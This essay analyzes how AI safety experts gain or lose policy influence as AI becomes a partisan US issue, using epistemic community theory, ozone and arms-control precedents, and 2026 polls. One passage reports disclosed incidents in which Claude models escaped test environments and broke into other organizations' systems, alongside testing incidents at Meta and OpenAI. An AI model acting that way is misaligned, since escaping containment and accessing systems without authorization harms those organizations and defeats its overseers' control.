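# How technical AI safety experts keep or lose policy influence when AI becomes a partisan issue

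## The AI safety community and the arrival of party politics

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The AI safety community consists of the researchers and policy staff in that field who study how the most advanced AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe and what would prevent one. For years they addressed a specialist audience, briefing officials, answering questions from congressional staff and writing technical guidance. Neither American party had much of a position on what they said.

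By the end of 2026, both parties were campaigning on AI. Donors with opposed views of regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, and voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. AI safety specialists still give advice, but the politicians they advise now have to consider what their voters and party leaders want to hear.

### Who belongs to the community

The AI safety community has no membership list, and its members are spread across companies, universities, non-profits and governments. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ teams who test those models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to make them behave as intended. University groups do related research. Non-profits include METR, which measures how much AI systems can do without human help, and the Center for AI Safety, which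 combines research with advocacy. Governments joined later, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a public office with its own technical staff, in 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it fails, as central to these offices' work. Probably somewhat over a thousand people worked full time on very large AI risks in 2025, which is few for a field with this much reach into government.

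*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces the AI safety community to circles that formed from the early 2000s around the study of risks to human survival and two sets of moral ideas, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The paper examines how the community forms its members and opinions through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes an imagined computer science student who reads a book on superintelligence, joins a forum, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the forum's papers in the evenings. Several hundred people like this student, spread across industry, academia and policy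 organizations, would help explain the community's steady presence in debates about AI. Money also helped. In 2022 a fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made grants to many of the community's projects. The community survived FTX's bankruptcy that same year.

This closeness draws criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research conduct, draws on Ahmed and colleagues in warning that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has outsized influence over policy, and that members may come to think alike. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, adds that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside the universities may have lost some of the universities' strengths along with their burdens. A good reputation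 inside a small network helps an expert with officials who already know someone in it, but elections bring in many new legislators, who may know nobody there.

People also disagree about who belongs to the AI safety community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that people in the field don't use "AI safety" for all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, though that is the simplest definition. They tend to use it for work on the gravest risks, while a separate group of researchers and activists, usually called the AI ethics community, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause. The term is ambiguous in politics as well. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy, notes that one tracker of campaign money uses "pro-safety" for both a faction that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and a faction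 that thinks the problem is who controls it. A politician who promises "AI safety" may be referring to either of these concerns or to something else.

### The harms in question

One harm that the AI safety community tries to prevent is an AI system acting against the people who run it, by pursuing a goal in a way that they did not intend and would have stopped had they known. In 2026 this behavior went beyond laboratory demonstrations. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' computer systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. None of these was a catastrophe, but researchers worry about the same behavior in a system that is far more capable or that hides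 what it is doing.

Biological misuse is a different problem because the danger starts with the user. Someone with bad intentions and modest training might get enough help from a model to make or spread a pathogen. Some remedies apply to the model, which can refuse certain requests, and others don't involve AI, such as checks by companies that make genetic material to order.

Another concern is large cyberattacks, in which AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Chemical weapons are often listed as well.

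Officials of both parties have included these harms in government documents, and companies have included them in their own. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But unlike the risk of an engineered pathogen, a new data center might raise people's electricity bills.

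### Access, influence, salience and polarization

People who talk about experts and politics tend to confuse access with influence. An expert has *access* when decision-makers consult, brief or appoint them, and *influence* when they change what those decision-makers decide. Access makes influence possible but does not guarantee it.

In 2023 a bipartisan group of senators held a series of AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. This was about as much access as experts can expect, but their influence is much harder to find. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* followed, listing areas of consensus that the senators thought merited bipartisan consideration. The senators thanked the participants and wrote that the forums had helped to inform the roadmap, but such acknowledgments are customary and the roadmap was not binding. The House went a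 little further. Its Science Committee passed a bill in 2024 to authorize a federal center for evaluating AI systems, but the bill had apparently not become law by January 2026, when the committee was still describing what it would do. Experts can also have influence without access, as when a published finding changes the vote of a legislator who has never met its author.

*Salience* is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue. *Polarization* is how far views on it divide along party lines. An issue can be salient without being polarized. If a town's tap water turns brown, residents will talk about little else and the council will set aside other business, but Republicans and Democrats will all want clean water for the same reasons. A party divide may develop later if one side blames a private utility and the other blames the council, or it may never develop.

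The November 2026 votes on data centers looked a little like a case of high salience without polarization. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local measures went against the industry, and populists of the left and the right took the same side. Other parts of the AI debate look much more like ordinary party politics, and an expert who confuses the two situations will misjudge the audience. When an issue is highly salient, experts get more invitations but also face more competition for politicians' attention. Polarization changes who invites them and how a party's supporters view an expert who accepts.

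### An American timeline

Until about 2022, AI was largely a bipartisan subject in American politics. The House had an AI caucus from 2017 and the Senate from 2019. In 2020, Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, wrote a series of policy papers together. *Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills, two lawmakers press cohesive strategy*, from Kelly's office, describes one on AI and work that made 25 recommendations. Congress passed its first broad AI law, the National AI Initiative Act, as part of the annual defense bill. The Wilson Center titled its article on that bill *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern*.

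AI legislation also drew support from both parties in the states. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) counts nearly 150 AI bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, some with solid bipartisan support. However, only 129 of the 7,355 state legislators contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover bills that passed, which probably makes the period look more harmonious than it was. Still, the federal record also suggests that the parties were not sharply divided.

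These conditions suited experts who liked to work quietly. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which covers AI researchers in general, describes them as having access to top decision-makers in companies and politics. It also describes them as focusing on the early terms of the debate and on its technocratic phases, when officials and specialists settle matters among themselves.

In 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies and then, in October, signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists the order's aims as safety and security, privacy, equity and civil rights, protection for consumers and workers, and innovation and competition. The order therefore combined testing of powerful models with several subjects on which the parties had disagreed for decades. Congress had not yet divided over AI, and that same month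 the law firm Covington still saw bipartisan interest and support, in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). But Biden had acted by executive order, which the next president could cancel.

Donald Trump cancelled the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on returning to office in January 2025, and AGORA lists it as defunct. He issued a new order that month intended to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute and dropped the word "safety".

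A good part of the technical agenda survived the change of party, but the parts that sounded Democratic did not. Calling this the expulsion of the experts is therefore too simple. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, describes the administration's plan of July 2025. The plan called for research on keeping AI systems under human control, federal tests of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and screening of orders for genetic material. It also told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. According to the committee, the plan also matched many recommendations that a bipartisan House task force made in December 2024.

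On September 29, 2026, after the run of break-ins by AI models, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It took much the same form as the agreement Biden had obtained three years earlier, but the politics had changed a good deal. Basu describes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, as a "MAGA bogeyman", a villain to Trump's supporters. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

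Five weeks later the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Republican seats in the Senate, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, and more than 40 in the House, by Gage's account. Observers disagree about how much AI contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with shaping key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, call its effect on the congressional races unclear. The cautious view seems safer, because almost any theme a winning party used will look effective after a wave that large.

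The Democrats take over in January 2027 without an agreed AI policy, and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect them to split over it. Any AI bill will also need the signature of a Republican president, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim reckons that 56 Democratic senators, a number that looked possible the morning after the election, would have to win over four Republicans. An expert who wants a law on catastrophic risk therefore needs both parties to listen in the same year, which has become harder to achieve.

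When do technical experts keep their influence after an issue becomes partisan, and what do they give up to keep it? They might lose the trust of the other side, lose their independence from whoever grants them access, or stay silent about dangers that no voter has asked about. The United States is the main case because the change there has been fast and is well documented. Britain, the comparison case, founded its AI safety institute in the same year as the United States, under a Conservative government, and Labour took office the year after. British experts have therefore also experienced a change of governing party, but AI has not become a campaign issue there on anything like the American scale.

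## How expert groups gain influence over policy

The best-known account of how experts gain influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he argued that governments with different interests sometimes settle on the same policy partly because of epistemic communities, which are networks of specialists who agree on how a problem works and what to do about it.

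Members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about causes, tests for judging claims and a policy aim. Their values give them a reason to act. Their beliefs about causes cover what produces the problem and which measures would change it. They set the tests among themselves, and they pursue the policy aim presumably because they think it will make people better off. For example, a group of doctors might want to protect children from lead poisoning, trace it to old paint, trust blood tests to measure it and press the city to strip the paint. If half of them blamed the water pipes instead, they would still be doctors and might still run a good charity, but they wouldn't agree on whether the city should strip the paint or replace the pipes.

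Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from professions and interest groups. Economists form a profession, with shared training but no shared goal, while Keynesians could form an epistemic community within it. An interest group has a shared goal and can keep it whatever the evidence shows. Members of an epistemic community are supposed to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about cause and effect, a demanding standard that many self-described experts would fail.

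### From uncertainty to institutions

Experts begin to gain influence when policymakers don't understand a problem well enough to judge their options. An ambassador can help a minister predict how another country will vote, but a minister who hears that a gas may be destroying a layer of the atmosphere doesn't know what is happening, what would follow from acting or waiting, or even which choice would help the government stay popular. Haas stresses this political uncertainty because leaders who can't tell where their own interests lie have little basis for overruling the experts. Habit may still keep officials from asking for help, so it often takes a crisis to make them ask. Sometimes experts cause that crisis by publishing an alarming result.

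Officials then look for someone to interpret the measurements. Experts can shape the decision before anyone makes it by explaining the causes of the problem, warning of side effects elsewhere and ruling out unworkable options. Officials may never learn about the options that the experts ruled out.

Some of these experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they help make the routine decisions that follow a law or treaty. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create. For example, a testing office can keep applying its founders' ideas long after ministers have stopped reading the founders' reports.

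Haas treats the experts' shared knowledge as accepted belief, which later findings may overturn, and studies its political effect, so his account does not require the experts to be right. He leaves open when uncertain leaders will defer to experts, which matters a great deal for AI. Scholars of organizations expect such leaders to defer to anyone who gives credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves ends they already have or wins them allies. Contributors to the 1992 collection that Haas introduced drew on both views.

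Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposed that internal cohesion explains much of why some expert communities do better than others. A group will probably persuade more people if its members were selected and trained in similar ways, meet often, share professional norms and identify with one another. Cross describes senior European Union military officials who, when their governments order them to oppose a settled consensus, sometimes skip the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

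This is a hypothesis, and Cross leaves much of the testing to later research. Cross also doubts that crises matter as much as Haas suggested. Uncertainty is normal in international affairs. A crisis increases experts' access more reliably than their influence, since policymakers may consult them more often without following their advice. Experts may need to have earned policymakers' attention before a crisis begins.

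### The scientists who protected the ozone layer

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting upward and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. This was hard to check because at least 192 chemical reactions take place in that part of the atmosphere, and forecasts of the damage varied widely with assumptions about how fast CFC use would grow. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's study of the case, describes how atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials pushed for controls despite this uncertainty.

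The scientists working to protect the ozone layer had direct access to policymakers. Haas's chart of the group's members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Rowland and Molina beside researchers at Harvard, NASA, the Max Planck Institute and the British Antarctic Survey. It also lists two State Department officials, one of whom, Richard Benedick, led the American negotiators.

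Dunlop points out in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000) that they also promoted the Molina and Rowland hypothesis before it was confirmed, because they firmly agreed on it and feared that waiting could make the damage irreversible. In 1985 British researchers reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and 93 countries agreed on a ban in 1990. The US Senate approved the protocol without a dissenting vote under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who was skeptical of regulation.

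According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the scientists' most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. As a result, European governments that had been shielding their own chemical companies faced an American government that wanted controls and a large American competitor that had come to accept them.

*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives companies a larger role. Ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, so the companies with the technology had unusual power over what governments could achieve. The two accounts are compatible, since the scientists' work explains why governments first looked at CFCs, and the prospect of substitutes probably explains much of why controls became affordable. AI companies are in a harder position than DuPont was, because rules on advanced AI would restrict the product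 they most want to sell and no one has a harmless substitute ready.

### Arms control and the test ban

Nuclear strategists had much less evidence, since no two countries had ever fought a nuclear war. Their authority rested on theory, including economic models and game theory. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler studies the American scientists and strategists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s.

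Their main argument was that if two countries can each strike back after absorbing an attack, neither gains by attacking first. A system that shoots down incoming missiles upsets this balance, because the country it protects might hope to survive the retaliation. Its opponent will then build more missiles to get through, and in a crisis may be tempted to fire early. They concluded that two enemies could become safer by agreeing to leave themselves open to attack. Adler notes that most senior military officers found this kind of theory odd.

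The strategists had help from inside government, which had chosen many of them as advisers. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, ran the staff of an official study of nuclear defense in 1957 and became convinced that no program could protect the population if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. He then joined the president's new science advisory committee. The American government eventually adopted the strategists' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and Soviet officials came to share enough of them for the two countries to sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defenses.

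Adler describes this community as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, some of whom thought a nuclear war could be won. The community won partly with the help of people who didn't accept its theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that the treaty's supporters served three purposes at once: disarmament, a stable balance and an advantage over the other side. A senator could vote for the treaty because it saved money on missile defense, without considering game theory.

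Scientists had a harder time in the earlier debate over nuclear testing. By the late 1950s, the public was worried about radioactive fallout from test explosions. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists who wanted the tests to stop, and warned of cancers and birth defects. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, replied that the danger was tiny and that the country needed the tests. The two men, both highly qualified, debated the issue on television in 1958.

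Scientists also disagreed about whether a country could cheat on a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how a network of monitoring stations might detect secret tests. A study that Adler cites found that the Western participants often expected to convince the Eastern ones by logical argument. The experts agreed on a report, but new data from American underground tests soon made small explosions look harder to detect. A physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, also calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern. Supporters of a ban doubted that any country would go to the trouble.

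In 1963 Teller urged the Senate to reject a test-ban treaty and other senior scientists urged it to accept, so senators on each side could quote a physicist. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The scientists who wanted a ban therefore got much of what they wanted without settling the argument among experts. Haas observes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials tend to resolve an issue on its political merits.

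The quarrel also damaged scientists' standing as neutral judges. The historian Margaret Gowing, whom Adler quotes, concluded that the scientists of the atomic era had turned out to be "remarkably like the politicians". It is harder to establish how much confidence the wider public lost, but viewers who had watched two eminent scientists contradict each other probably trusted the next one less.

### Does the AI safety community qualify?

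Some people close to the AI safety community have noticed the resemblance to the arms controllers. *The emergence of cooperation*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article and describes those scientists and strategists as similar in many ways to effective altruists.

The AI safety community fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community most closely on values. Its members want to prevent very large harms, and ethnographic work by Ahmed and colleagues traces that commitment to effective altruism and longtermism. Newer members, such as a government engineer who tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, may never have read moral philosophy, but they share the aim, which is all the definition requires on this point.

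The match is weaker on causes. Most members of the community think a very capable AI system could come to act against the people who run it, but AI experts in general have not settled on that view. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might fail to control. Of the respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

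The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Skeptics could need better information, as a member of the AI safety community might conclude, or they could have had little reason to learn the vocabulary of an argument they found unconvincing. Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether unfamiliarity caused the doubt or resulted from it.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe before 2100 and 11 who were not, and had them read and debate the arguments for weeks. Neither group changed its view much, and the typical estimate of the risk ended at about 20 percent in the worried group and about 0.1 percent in the skeptical group. Both groups expected very powerful AI within the century, so the pace of technical progress was not their main disagreement. Many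 of the skeptics were experienced forecasters without a background in AI, so the study is better evidence of how well the arguments persuade people outside the field than of what AI researchers think. The result is discouraging for experts who have only a short meeting to persuade a senator.

The AI safety community assesses claims partly through forum debates, forecasts and prize competitions, which its members respect but many other scientists do not. Haas requires only that members share tests of validity, but experts also need officials to recognize their expertise. Forecasts of human extinction are difficult to score. Evaluations of models are easier to defend because outsiders with access to the same model can repeat them. A new code of research conduct was proposed for the field in 2026, which suggests that its standards were still unsettled.

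The community has a shared policy aim, but it is narrow. Most members favor testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, and much of the community's advice to governments is about how to do this. Members disagree about nearly every larger question. Some build frontier models because they think careful companies should be in the lead, while others think nobody should be building them.

The AI safety community, then, only partly meets Haas's strict definition of an epistemic community. It probably meets the looser standard Adler applied to the arms controllers, whose factions had common ground against their rivals. It also does well on Cross's measures of cohesion, since many members came in through the same reading lists, career programs and forums. Cross thinks strong social ties can help a group get past substantive disagreements. Those ties can also make the group look like a clique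 to outsiders.

### Bargaining, self-interest and missing failures

One objection to the theory is that its evidence comes mostly from successes. The cases on which Haas built it show the most influence that experts can have, so they may overstate how much experts usually have. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but reports that researchers rarely identify a community by its shared beliefs and often use the phrase for any group of experts who give advice.

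The 1992 collection also contains less flattering cases. In Haas's summary, John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the postwar economy suggested that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". Whale scientists lost much of their political influence in the 1970s as environmental campaigners gained ground. Dunlop proposes a more modest measure of success, whether decision-makers learned anything from the experts, regardless of what policy followed. This measure is sensible for researchers, but teaching decision-makers isn't enough for an expert who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

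The negotiation scholar James Sebenius made a more damaging objection in the same 1992 collection. Experts start with a "natural coalition" of people who share their beliefs, but it is seldom large enough to get a policy adopted. To build a "winning coalition", they have to bargain with people who want other things. The ozone and missile treaties both fit this description. A chemical company supported the ozone treaty, and politicians who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union supported the missile treaty.

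Dunlop largely accepts the point and agrees that Haas's framework has no room for the bargaining. She suggests that researchers examine which of a community's beliefs are flexible. A group that could change its policy proposal without changing its beliefs about causes would find allies more easily. For AI safety experts, this might mean accepting a weaker testing rule than they wanted while still saying plainly what they think the models could do.

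Critics have also asked whether experts serve their own careers or countries. Haas answers that shared beliefs offset pressure to tell politicians what they want to hear, but not all the evidence supports him. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe in which left-right values and nationality influenced their policy preferences. Experts can hold sincere beliefs about causes and still let their politics shape their advice.

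### When parties have already taken sides

In Haas's account, experts have a chance to influence policy because politicians don't know what they want. A party position takes away much of that chance. A legislator may understand AI no better than before, but once party leaders and allies have signaled which side to take, the legislator knows which vote is safe. Credible advice then has to compete with the party's position, and scholars who expect leaders to accept only advice that suits them seem more likely to be right.

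*'Neutral' experts?* (Rietig, 2014) draws on interviews about international climate talks with officials and politicians from 26 countries, and with experts who tried to influence them. Scientific consensus had brought the delegates closer together on the need to act, but they interpreted the same findings differently depending on what their governments wanted from the negotiations. The comparison is imperfect because the delegates represented countries, not parties, but it suggests that agreement among experts would not by itself end a partisan argument about AI.

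Dunlop describes how some governments have assembled groups of specialists to justify decisions they had already made. Rival politicians can do the same with rival groups. For example, European and American authorities used different experts' readings of the same evidence to defend opposite policies on growth hormones in cattle. AI experts are so divided that each party should have little trouble finding some who agree with it.

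Experts would keep more influence over questions that the parties haven't answered. Cross reviews studies that found experts persuade more in the technocratic phase of a decision than when they try to change broad political beliefs. A party may have a firm position on whether to regulate AI but none on how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Political salience doesn't necessarily reduce experts' influence, since one scholar in Cross's review found them more persuasive on issues that were both uncertain and politically salient. A shock can also reopen a question that seemed closed, as the break-ins by AI models in 2026 apparently did for the Trump administration.

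Timing therefore matters more than in a quiet policy area. The negotiators Rietig interviewed could make the most use of expert input before their governments had fixed a position, and the two American parties have not yet fixed their positions on several parts of AI policy.

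## How a technical issue becomes a party issue

Party leaders pay little attention to most policy areas. A small set of officials, legislators, experts and interest groups, which political scientists call a policy subsystem, sets the rules for crop insurance or radio frequencies with little outside attention. An issue becomes partisan when outsiders join the argument and party leaders find a reason to take opposite sides. By late 2026, this had happened to some parts of the AI debate, while others had drawn in outsiders without splitting along party lines.

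### How a conflict widens

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that draws a crowd. The onlookers outnumber the fighters, so whichever side they join will probably win. The losing side therefore has a reason to involve them, while the winning side would prefer that they stay out. An AI company that gets the rules it wants from a friendly agency doesn't need publicity, but a researcher who has failed to persuade the same agency might go to a reporter.

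*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes how a small group lost control of American nuclear policy. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, a congressional committee and the industry controlled that policy, and most press coverage presented the technology as progress. Critics then shifted attention from cheap electricity to accidents and waste, and took their complaints to judges, state regulators and other committees of Congress. Each new forum produced more bad news, which attracted more critics. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for the industry's decline.

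A shock can speed up this process, as the break-ins by AI models did in 2026, but the process also depends on how people describe a problem and where they argue about it.

Party leaders might take sides because they see votes in the issue, because a donor cares about it, or because it offers a way to attack the president. In *Dividers, Not Uniters*, Frances Lee (2008) studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators split more along party lines on issues the president had taken up, including some with little ideological content. Senators had a stake in whether the president succeeded, whatever they thought of the policy.

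Voters then learn which side their party is on. Few have time to read about model evaluations, so they rely on partisan cues, which are signals from party leaders and their allies. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous welfare proposal or a strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous proposal and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students which party's legislators supported a proposal, most followed their own party, even when that meant liberals endorsed strict limits. They believed the label had hardly affected them.

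### The climate precedent

Climate change went through all these stages. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. In 1997 Gallup found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points, although the scientific evidence had become considerably stronger.

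Many Republican voters may have become skeptical of climate change as much by reacting against Democrats as by following their own leaders. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) analyzed decades of news coverage and found that messages from Democratic politicians, who consistently favored action, were more common than messages from Republican politicians, who were less consistent. Republican voters became more skeptical as Democratic messages became more frequent. Companies and conservative groups also paid to spread doubt, which is a common explanation for the skepticism.

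Climate scientists gained famous allies, above all Al Gore, who may have made Republicans less willing to listen to them. Timing can't settle whether this happened, because the same years brought a fight over the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that many Republicans thought would hurt the economy. But an AI safety expert who turns down every prominent Democrat to avoid losing Republicans will find it hard to get a bill passed.

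### State legislators before the parties took sides

Jacobson and colleagues studied AI at an earlier stage, when most legislators had not received any cue. Between late 2021 and early 2022 they surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states. They also wrote four case studies on five laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, examining the votes, testimony and debates. They looked for four possible triggers of a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy subsystem the issue becomes attached to.

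Sixty-five percent of the surveyed legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about the role of government. Support for expanding the government's capacity and expertise on AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, and two thirds of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. This is a warning for the AI safety community, because a public office that tests powerful models expands government capacity, even on a small budget.

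The Idaho case shows how redefining the problem can save a bill. In 2019 legislators debated software that predicts which defendants are safe to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor at first wanted proof that such software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias existed, the sponsor settled for requiring that the public be able to see how the software worked. The amended bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill, and its trade association worked on the draft.

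In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the 2019 agreement was partly a pseudo-consensus, in which Democrats saw a weak rule as a first step and Republicans saw it as a way to avoid a stronger one.

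Two Colorado laws show the sharpest contrast. In 2021 the state passed a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. No academic testified. A year later Colorado restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. This was a stricter kind of rule, yet some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence, all in favor, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software.

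The academics may well have helped. In the survey, legislators of both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But the academics may also have faced an easier audience, because the two bills differed in other ways. The insurance bill threatened a well-organized industry that had dealt with legislators for decades. The facial recognition bill mostly restricted public agencies, some of which wanted guidance before they bought more of the technology.

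Jacobson and colleagues call one of the strategies in these cases *subsystem shopping*, which means choosing which subject the issue belongs to. Political scientists already used the term *venue shopping* for taking a dispute to a friendlier court, committee or level of government. Policing divides the parties, so supporters of the facial recognition bill also presented it as a schools issue. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in its Medicaid program, which made the jail software look like another case of government relying on technology it didn't understand.

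A test for whether an AI model can help make a pathogen could similarly be treated as a matter of national security, consumer protection or business regulation. Republicans have generally been most comfortable with national security. However, experts can choose the framing only if nobody has already set it, and Biden's 2023 executive order had put model testing in the same document as equity and civil rights.

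These findings call for some caution because the response rate was 2 percent and the focus on laws that passed leaves out any bill that a party split killed. The sample was also 65 percent Republican, so the Democratic figures rest on roughly 43 people, and nobody from California or Texas answered.

### Which AI questions divided voters in 2026

The party gap looks very different across surveys from 2026, partly because pollsters asked different questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the best evidence, because the center recruited people by random sampling and surveyed much the same group twice. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization that also samples randomly. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about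 how fast AI is developing a few months earlier.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked the most detailed questions about catastrophic risk, but it relied on volunteers from online panels, and the institute generally favors regulation. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports another result from the institute's polling. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* provides a baseline from a June 2025 survey.

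| View | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov, May–June 2026 |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | 66% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
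| Opposed to new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Prefer a formal review of advanced models to a lighter approach | 76% | 64% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, in the Miami Herald |
| Support a formal review before release | 64% | 66% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
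| Support controls on AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |

One of the widest gaps between the parties is over what the government has done so far. Republicans ran the federal government in 2026, so a Democrat who answers "too little" may be criticizing President Trump as much as describing AI policy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar pattern in confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats might well become more confident under a Democratic president.

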